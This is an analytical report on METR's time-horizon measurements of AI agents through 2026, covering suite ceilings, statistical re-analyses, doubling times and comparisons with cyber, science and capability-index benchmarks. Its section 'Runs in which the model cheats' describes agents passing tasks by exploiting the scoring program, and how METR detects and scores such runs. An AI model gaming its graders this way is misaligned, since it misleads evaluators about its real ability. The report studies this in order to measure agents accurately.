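On 3 March 2026, METR fixed its regularisation mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, fell 17%, from 14 hours 30 minutes to about 12 hours.

All the doubling times in METR's January comparison predate the correction, so the shortest is slightly too short. Over two years, a doubling time of 89 days produces 8.2 doublings. Cutting the last horizon by 20% removes 0.32 of a doubling. If the first horizon stays the same, 7.9 doublings remain, or one every 93 days. Over a single year, the same cut would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 97. These increases are rough upper limits for a fit through many models, since the correction also lowered some of the earlier horizons. The error changed the doubling time much less than starting in 2024 instead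 of 2023 did, but it mainly affected the newest points, which a policy would use to detect an acceleration.

METR continued to examine its method after the correction. Its *Notes* list a 20 March study by Alexander Barry on how modelling choices affect the horizons.

### The ceiling at 16 hours

TH1.1 was meant to measure stronger models, and at first it did so more precisely than TH1. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that the tasks behind the original horizons had mostly taken its contractors eight hours or less, so it had to build longer ones. The tasks in TH1.1 soon became too short as well.

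*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how measurement noise affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's 12-hour horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier, so the chart appeared to show a sudden acceleration. But METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or roughly a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.5 months. David Rein of METR wrote of such results, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The journalist Timothy B. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

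To place the 50% point securely, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and longer tasks that it usually fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so too few failures remained to show where its curve drops, and the fit has to extend the curve past most of the data. For example, if a hypothetical model solves 80% of eight-hour tasks and its log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, its log-odds at eight hours are 1.39. Its curve then reaches 50% after 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 more doublings, at about 40 hours. If it solves 85% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the log-odds are 1.73 and the horizon is about 59 hours. TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so this five-point difference, which raises the horizon by almost half, amounts to one or two tasks.

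On 8 May, about 14 weeks (roughly one doubling time) after introducing TH1.1, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and posted the notice that its suite could not reliably measure anything longer. A lower bound can show that a model has passed 16 hours, but it is of little use for estimating a doubling time, because models with horizons of 17 and 60 hours would get the same entry even though they imply different slopes.

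By August, METR still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3. Because the newest models were either missing or above the suite's ceiling, TH1.1 provided little evidence about the pace of progress after the spring.

### Runs in which the model cheats

For the most capable models, the horizon also depends on how METR treats cheating. An agent can pass some tasks by exploiting the program that scores them, for instance by finding the expected answer instead of doing the work. After each evaluation, METR looks for such behaviour in the runs using keyword searches, language models and manual review. Several people then check the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores.

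METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of at least 24, or 4.6 doublings, which is more than 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The lowest figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and the highest would put it four doublings ahead.

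If a cheating run counts as a failure, the horizon reflects only work the model did as intended. This can understate its ability, because a model that found a shortcut might also have solved the task properly. If the run counts as a success, the model gets credit for work it did not do. Leaving such runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on its other runs of similar length, which is doubtful if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. The two higher figures are also far above the 16-hour ceiling, so they would be unreliable even if everyone agreed on how to score cheating.

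This problem leaves the doubling time unaffected only if older and newer models cheat equally often. If newer models cheat more, counting cheating as failure lengthens the measured doubling time, and counting it as success shortens it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length doubles 3.3 times in a year. The choice of scoring changed the measured task length of GPT-5.6 Sol alone by more than that.

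### The November 2026 update

METR replaced the overloaded suite with TH2 on 20 November 2026. TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the update in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's results on how far public models could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they conclude that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

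*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

That is about 110 days, and whether it means that progress has sped up depends on the earlier figure with which one compares it:

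| Earlier figure | Earlier doubling time | Apparent speed-up ratio at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| TH1.1, since 2019 | 196.5 days | 1.8 |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 1.2 |
| TH1, since 2024 | 109 days | 1.0 |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 0.8 |

The same doubling time of 3.6 months can thus look like a pace that has nearly doubled, held steady, or slowed by a fifth. Only a comparison over the same period is informative. If the figure describes the trend since 2024, it should be compared with the 109 and 89 days, and it shows no sign of a recent acceleration. It would also fall within the range that a change of suite produced in January. If it describes the trend since 2023, it should be compared with 131 days, and part of the modest speed-up would come from adding the fast year of 2026 to the slow year of 2023.

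METR's original estimate, from March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, but press reports by Newsroom America and Faisal both say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. Four months is closer to the later TH1.1 figure for models since 2023. A reader who starts from four months instead of seven will see a slight acceleration rather than a near doubling of the pace.

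GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a week fits the reported trend, but it would also fit somewhat faster or slower ones. OpenAI released the model in early September 2026, about 210 days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the horizon in September would be about 45 hours with a doubling time of 110 days, about 36 hours with 131 days, and about 62 hours with 89 days. All three are arguably "about a work week", and the starting horizon could have been anything from 5 to 66 hours.

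Switching suites partway through a trend line can also change its slope. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on TH1.1 than on TH1, which is 0.63 of a doubling. Suppose TH2 gave horizons 55% longer than TH1.1 would, and a trend line used TH1.1 for models at the start of a year and TH2 for those at the end. If the line had a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would show 3.3 doublings in that year, but 0.63 of them would come from the change of suite. The remaining 2.7 correspond to a doubling time of 4.4 months. If TH2 gave shorter horizons than TH1.1, the measured doubling time would be too long instead of too short. Measuring the same models on both suites, as METR did in January, gives the size of the jump, but this becomes harder as the gap between suites grows. The newest models are above TH1.1's ceiling, and the oldest fail nearly every task in a suite of week-long tasks.

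Human times are also more expensive to measure for longer tasks. At METR's usual four attempts per task, a task that takes a working week needs 160 hours of paid work, and 31 such tasks would need almost 5,000 hours, plus more to make up for contractors who fail. Estimates are the obvious substitute, though they may be inaccurate for long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under various treatments of the uncertainty in human times. The analysis could not test whether METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which might bias the slope.

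METR also tested models on work that needs judgment, and they did much worse. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often questioned what benchmarks measure, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results.

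The gap probably comes from how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use on tasks where nobody can define success exactly or where results take a long time to appear, such as choosing a new research direction.

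OpenAI's figures suggest that METR's horizons can be much longer than the horizons on a company's real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This puts the 50% horizon at around two or three hours, less than a tenth of the working week that the best models reach on METR's suite. The tasks and scoring differ, so the comparison is rough, but OpenAI's tasks are the kind of work that an acceleration threshold is supposed to track.

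## What re-analyses of the same data find

METR publishes the results of individual runs, so outsiders can fit their own curves to the same data. Re-analyses in 2026 mostly found the same doubling time as METR, even when their time horizon estimates for individual models differed from METR's by a third or more. They cast more doubt on whether every doubling represents the same amount of progress than on the doubling time itself.

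### Other curves through the same results

Alexander Barry's March 2026 study for METR focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and was closest to the upper end of the task suite. He refitted its results with eleven other curves and fitting methods. The 50% horizons from reasonable methods varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Compared with METR's method, most alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon.

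The cause is how the fit handles failures on easy tasks. METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model achieves only 90%, the fitting procedure penalizes the mismatch heavily and flattens the whole curve to reduce it. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so failures on easy tasks can lengthen the 50% horizon. Barry demonstrated this by changing every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The same change did not substantially alter the 50% horizons of other models.

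A few tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve does. About 15% of TH1.1 is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. When Barry left out the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from four RE-Bench tasks, which Opus 4.5 had completed a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 nearly always completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. The drop is about three quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at 131 days per doubling. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point about 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours and METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length.

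Barry also compared how well the fits predicted held-out results. For each model, he left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. Using one slope for all models gave the best predictions. The separate slopes in METR's method seem to have captured mostly noise.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, changed more of METR's method. He replaced METR's two separate fits with one that estimates model abilities, task difficulties and the trend over time together, and he let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Assuming exponential growth, he estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's 131 days for models since 2023. Moss warns that his interval is too narrow because he, like METR, treated the human completion times as exact.

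But two of the other curves that fit Moss's data equally well grow faster than an exponential. The exponential reaches a horizon of one working month in September 2028, and a curve with steadily accelerating growth reaches it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years of work, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. Kwa objected that the alternatives would probably fit the models from 2019 onwards badly. Moss added the older models and found that the curves still fitted about equally well, but no smooth curve fitted the kink just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet well. The average pace since 2023 is therefore much better established than the pace at the latest point, which a rate trigger has to measure.

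Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Some tasks are far harder than others of the same length, and he thought METR's figures applied only to tasks of average difficulty. He estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon on a randomly chosen task at 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15. Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so the spread in difficulty already affects the curve's shape. Moss then withdrew his description of METR's method, but not his estimate. In the same discussion, a statistician who works with METR reported that a similar analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Even if Moss is right, correcting the error would shift the whole trend down but barely change its slope.

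### Errors in the human times

All these fits treat the time a human needs for each task as known. Barry measured the error in these times by comparing several people's times on the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with the times people later achieved. He concluded that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four.

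Random errors of this size give too much credit to strong models that solve the tasks with the longest recorded times, because many of those times will have come out too high by chance. Barry tried two corrections. Capping every task at eight hours shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. He also added noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed as the noise grew, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. This cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry puts little weight on the exact figure and cannot rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

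The correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so it changes only the end of the trend. The horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 six months later, which is 1.75 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. Using the corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 gives 1.1 doublings, or one every 5.5 months. The same runs could therefore suggest faster or slower progress than a 4.3-month doubling time, depending on which horizon is used for Opus 4.6. This comparison is crude because it uses only two models, and GPT-5's figure predates METR's March correction.

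ErnestScribbler's check of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. At most, that would turn 131 days into 118 or 144, far short of the halving needed to meet an acceleration threshold. The horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and if the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than they should have been, by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, while Barry's noise correction lowers them, and nobody has yet settled the net effect.

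ErnestScribbler has asked METR for more data to test whether it gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the human times are too short on the tasks that determine the newest horizons, and the true trend is steeper than the measured one. How much steeper depends on where in the range the bias sets in. A bias of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings. Spread evenly over the suite's range of about 13 doublings, it would shorten the doubling time by around 9%. If the entire bias built up during one year in which the measured horizon doubled every 89 days, that year would contain 5.3 doublings instead of 4.1, and the doubling time would be 69 days.

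At the early end of the trend, Kwa argues in a January note for METR that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. In a rough comparison of GPT-2 with o3, those values give doubling times of 5.4 and 6.7 months. The sixfold difference has a fairly small effect because it is spread over six years of growth.

### Whether every doubling is an equal step

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the doubling as a unit of measurement in October 2026, using TH1.1's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They started from Barry's best-scoring fit, which is METR's logistic formula with one slope *b* for all the models and a separate ability *a* for each. This fit makes every doubling equal by construction. Doubling the 50% horizon requires *a* to rise by *b*, which raises the log-odds of success by *b* on every task, whether the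 horizon goes from 8 to 16 minutes or from 8 to 16 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian then replaced METR's straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty for AI with a flexible curve, *f*, on which doublings need not be equal:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* · *f*(log₂(*t*))

Nguyen and Fithian converted human time into difficulty for AI with a monotone spline, a smooth curve of joined pieces that never turns downwards. METR had already tried splines without improving on the shared-slope fit. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted a separate spline to each model, whereas they used the results of all 26 models to determine the shape of one shared curve.

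Their other fit uses item response theory and gives each task a difficulty of its own:

difficulty of a task = *f*(log₂(*t*)) + deviation of its family + deviation of the task

The fit estimates the deviations based on which models solve the task. It also accounts for repeated runs mostly agreeing. If runs were independent, a model's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, this happens in 83% of cases. Eight runs of one task therefore provide much less information than eight separate tests, so the fit gives them less weight.

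The fitted *f* is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI model, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is on average hardly harder than one that takes three. A small improvement in a model can therefore lengthen its horizon a lot in this range. In an invented example, *b* is 0.6 and *f* climbs at a quarter of its usual rate between 3 and 30 minutes. Going from a 30-minute horizon to a five-hour one raises the log-odds on every task by 2.0, so the model now solves 88% of the time a task it used to solve half the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30, also a tenfold increase, raises the log-odds by only 0.5, and the success rate on such a task rises from 50% to 62%.

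To check that the bend was more than overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways, two of which test the 50% and 80% horizons directly, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both new fits scored better than the shared-slope fit on all 12 combinations of score and weighting, and the shared-slope fit had scored better than METR's published method on 11. The advantage is clear only when all the models are pooled, because the results for most single models are too uncertain. Much of it comes from six models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of whose new horizons lie outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the fits are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the chart.

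They mention their most useful result for a rate trigger almost in passing. When they plotted the abilities from the item-response fit directly, rescaled to match METR's axis, the points fell almost exactly on METR's published horizons, closer than their own improved horizons did. A model's ability depends on its results on all 228 tasks, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on it. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability in roughly equal steps, with labels that are somewhat wrong between 2 and 30 minutes.

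Leading models crossed the flat stretch between the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and the end of 2024. A horizon that converted ability into human time correctly would have risen quickly through those lengths while ability rose only a little, so its doubling time would have shortened without any faster progress. METR's horizon estimates human time less accurately but mostly avoids this false alarm, which makes it better for detecting faster progress, at least here. The faster growth since 2024 is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the flat stretch.

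The suite's longest tasks take 30 hours, and the relation may not stay straight beyond that length. Nguyen and Fithian warn that *f* could turn flat or steep again, and that checks on a straight-line fit would not detect it. If difficulty barely rises between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a model that masters 40-hour tasks will soon master 200-hour tasks. A suite with enough tasks of those lengths would then show several doublings in quick succession, and METR's successor suite has to measure the newest models in that range.

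Equal steps of ability might also take unequal amounts of research. Kwa's note for METR discusses a forecasting model from the group AI Futures that includes a number for how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. Depending on that number, the model's forecast for the first AI that can automate coding ranges from 2028 to 2050. Kwa says there is little data to set it, and refitting METR's runs cannot supply any, because the runs record what models can do and not what it took to build them.

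### Whether agents have a half-life

Doublings would have a simple common meaning if an agent ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time. The horizon would then work like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

chance of success = (1/2)^(*t* / horizon)

According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that a constant risk of failure per minute explains METR's original data well. Under constant risk, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks and on 99% of tasks of about 1.7 minutes, and doubling the horizon would always halve the risk per minute. Later analysts fitted curves in which the risk could change, and found that it declined with task length. In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls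 as a task goes on.

Zhao argues that neither conclusion follows from the horizon curve, because the curve compares different tasks rather than the same task at several lengths. Suppose half of all tasks are of a kind on which an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are of a kind on which its half-life is eight hours. On each task, its risk of failing is constant over time. Averaged over both kinds, the agent succeeds on 58% of one-hour tasks, 45% of two-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 32% of five-hour tasks. If all the tasks were of one kind, these figures would imply a 42% risk of failing in the first hour, 23% in the second and only 9% in the fifth. The risk appears to fall because the longer tasks that the agent still solves are nearly all of the easier kind. Demographers have known about this effect for decades. The frailest people in a population die first,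 so the survivors seem to age more slowly.

Zhao proves that the kind of curve METR fits is always compatible with a risk that rises within each task. Constant and falling risks may fit the same curve too, and measuring the curve more precisely would not help tell them apart.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two successful runs of a task of length *t* are as likely as one successful run of a similar task twice as long, even after averaging over easy and hard tasks. The curve for the probability that both runs succeed therefore lies one doubling to the left of the single-run curve. The gap is smaller than one doubling if the risk rises during a task, and at least one doubling if the risk never rises. Under constant risk, the length at which four runs all succeed half the time should also be a quarter of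 the length at which one run does. Zhao cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría that found the single-run length was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times the four-run length, which points to a small gap.

Zhao applied the test to METR's runs on TH1 and TH1.1. No model's 95% interval for the gap lay entirely above one doubling, so there was no evidence that risk declines. For the five TH1 models with horizons above 100 minutes, the intervals lay entirely below one doubling when the paired runs came from different batches, which would fit mistakes that compound as the agent works. On TH1.1, only three of the five models that Zhao could test in the same way gave that result. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely below one doubling.

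Even the TH1 result has a second possible explanation. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. The small gap would then reflect how well human time measures difficulty, not what happens inside a run. Telling the two explanations apart would require an experiment that gives agents the same task cut to several lengths. The test also relies on assumptions about how METR scheduled and repeated its runs, which Zhao could not check. Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and takes responsibility for having checked it.

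Mahendrakar's preprint compared the rival accounts and concluded that the 50% trend barely depends on which of them is right, while every forecast at high reliability does. The half-life idea would have given a reason to treat a doubling at eight minutes and a doubling at eight hours as the same achievement, but the evidence no longer supports it.

### How far the slope can be trusted

The doubling time is robust to these changes of method only if the definition of the horizon stays the same. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the horizon relative to people, as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than METR's contractors were. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

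Most of the gap could come from how the new horizon is defined. It is the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the contractors' curve, and people's success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If the model again has *a* = 4.2 and *b* = 0.6, and the contractors have an invented curve with *a* = 1.95 and *b* = 0.3, which puts their own 50% horizon at 90 minutes, the two curves cross at 181 minutes. Raising the model's *a* to 4.8 doubles its 50% horizon but moves the crossing to 724 minutes, which is two doublings. With a contractor slope of 0.43 instead of 0.3, one doubling of the 50% horizon would produce about 3.6 doublings on the new measure, which matches the ratio of 6.8 months to 1.9. The new measure therefore grows faster than METR's even when the models' progress is the same, and it depends on the weakest part of METR's data, the contractors' failures on long tasks. In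 the discussion under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the measure's inventor plays down the forecasts and says the main lesson is not to read METR's fixed-reliability trends as direct progress towards human level. A company and an outside evaluator who chose different definitions would still report speeds that differ by more than any acceleration threshold.

Once the definition is fixed, the measured pace depends most on the length of the period. Kwa still stands by the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months, but says that METR gathered too little data for some analyses of subsets. Opus 4.6's horizon changed by three quarters of a doubling when Barry left out the public tasks. At 131 days per doubling, an error of that size in the last horizon changes the measured pace by about 9% over three years, which contain 8.4 doublings. Over six months, which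 contain only 1.4 doublings, the same error could make progress look half as fast as it really was, or one and a half times as fast.

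## Doubling times in other kinds of work and on other benchmarks

The doubling times so far come almost entirely from METR's own task suites. If AI progress has a single speed, horizons on other organisations' tasks and in other fields should double at about the same rate. They roughly do on tasks with checkable answers, where they double every two to eight months, but self-driving has improved far more slowly.

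### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures time horizons on cyber tasks. A model has to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, for example by reverse engineering a program or attacking a website. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Every model gets 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. With this budget, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

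In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. The UK government repeated the figure in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Anyone using the eight-month estimate as a baseline would have calculated a speed-up ratio of 1.7 three months later. When AISI left out one model at a time, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The revision from 8 to 4.7 months was much larger, so this check captures only part of the uncertainty.

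Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, so a doubling every 4.7 months would have given about 43 minutes by late April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, and Mythos Preview did so on all six. AISI could not tell whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so, like METR, it had run out of tasks that the best models usually fail.

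The token budget also affects the slope. AISI needs a budget because success rates are otherwise too high to calculate a horizon. However, in longer simulated attacks on company networks, AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from more tokens. A fixed budget therefore holds back the newest models most, so the measured doubling time is longer than it would be if models had all the tokens they could use. METR gave its models enough computing power for their performance to level off. Two organisations could report different doubling times on the same tasks just because their token budgets differ.

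AISI also fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons for models since late 2024 and found a doubling every 4.2 months, or every 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. That is close to the 4.7 months AISI found with different tasks and experts. This agreement is good evidence that METR's recent trend is not specific to METR's suite. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because METR's suite also contains cyber tasks and both suites consist of self-contained problems with clear success criteria.

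### Science, mathematics, computer use and driving

METR had already looked further afield. For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), published in July of that year, Thomas Kwa and his colleagues ran almost no new experiments. They took existing benchmarks with public scores, found or guessed how long the tasks take people, and calculated 50% horizons. The quality of the human times varied a great deal:

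| Benchmark | Source of human times | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | Average of two experts' times for each question | 2–6 months |
| MATH (contest problems) | Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right | 2–6 months |
| Mock AIME (harder contest problems) | Estimates based on the exam's limit of 180 minutes for 15 questions | About 3 months |
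| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | Kwa's own typical times when preparing for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard | 2–6 months |
| OSWorld (operating a computer by sight) | Length of recorded demonstrations, adjusted for human failures | Similar to the benchmarks above |
| Tesla's driver-assistance system | Driving time, from distance at assumed speeds | About 20 months |
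| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video | No meaningful horizon |

The leading models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on the science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. METR describes computer use as about two years behind, which is consistent with a 50-fold gap, or 5.6 doublings, if horizons double every 4.3 months. Poor perception may explain much of the gap. In a sample of failed OSWorld attempts, over 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

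METR calculated the driving figure differently. It took the average distance that Tesla's system covers before the driver takes over, converted it to time and multiplied by ln(2), which assumes that the system is equally likely to fail in every minute. Drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Tesla's competitor Waymo is probably far ahead. The 20-month doubling time is therefore for one company's product and may not apply to self-driving in general.

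A doubling time also depends on how quickly tasks in a field get harder for AI as they get longer for people, which is the slope *b* in METR's logistic fit. Suppose a model's success rate on one-hour problems rises from 50% to 80% in a year, a gain of 1.39 in log-odds. If *b* is 0.6, the average on METR's suite, the horizon has grown by 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.2 months. If *b* is 1.2, it has grown by 1.2 doublings, or one every 10.4 months. Where METR had only a model's overall score on a benchmark, it could not estimate *b* and assumed 0.6. When it tried this on LiveCodeBench, where the true *b* is much higher, it overestimated how fast the horizon grew.

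Two fields can therefore have different doubling times even though models are improving equally fast in both. Within one field, the speed-up ratio depends only on how much the rate of improvement changes, as long as *b* stays the same. If models start gaining log-odds twice as fast, the doubling time halves, whether from 5.2 months to 2.6 or from 10.4 to 5.2.

In some fields, the length of a task barely predicts whether a model can do it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this is a poor measure of the model's ability, because a person with a video player doesn't need to watch the whole video to answer. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price range did not significantly predict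 whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, and in January 2026 Kwa wrote for METR that he still didn't know why it didn't predict success. METR concluded that a horizon measured in dollars would probably be meaningless for SWE-Lancer.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to measure task length without new human timings. They estimated each task's difficulty by applying item response theory to records of which models solved it. On METR's 170 original tasks, each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. They used that relationship to infer human times for real software fixes, machine learning competitions, professional office work and hacking challenges. The 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every six months.

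This result is only partly independent of METR's trend, although Liu and colleagues present it as an independent confirmation. Their scale comes from METR's tasks and human times. Their method counts any task that is hard for models as long, even if a person could do it in ten minutes. It would therefore turn SWE-Lancer's puzzling results into plausible human times, hiding the mismatch that METR found by comparing price with success.

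### An index without human times

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem of human times by not using any. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model gets one capability number, each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, and the predicted score is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these numbers to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Release dates play no part in the fit, and models that took several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. The published scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, which is the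 equal-step property that a rate trigger needs.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. The estimated speed-up ratio is 1.85, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Four years of data and 17 record-setting models were therefore too few to show whether the pace had doubled, or to date the change to within a year. Epoch did not test whether a smooth acceleration fits the data better than a sudden change.

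A newer analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, gives a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Growth on the index has not accelerated further since then. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

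When Epoch launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, a gain of 8.3 points a year implies a doubling time of 7.2 months, 15.5 points implies 3.9 months, and 14 points implies 4.3 months. These look very similar to METR's own figures, but the conversion rests on several assumptions.

The conversion assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but assume it for simplicity. They found that Claude models do better than predicted on software tasks and worse on tasks with images. Their formula for the horizon, e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58) minutes, gives Claude Opus 4 a horizon of 43 minutes, half the 86 minutes METR measured on TH1. With an error of a whole doubling for one model, the conversion is too inaccurate to judge a single release, though errors in both directions partly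 cancel over a long trend.

It also assumes that the number of points per doubling stays constant. Epoch's own figures cast doubt on this. Growth in METR's horizon sped up by only 40% in 2024, while growth in the index sped up by about 90%. If both are right, a doubling took about 1.3 times as many points after the change as before, so the figure of five points per doubling can be correct for at most one of the two periods. A rule that triggers at twice the old pace might then trigger on the index but not on the horizon.

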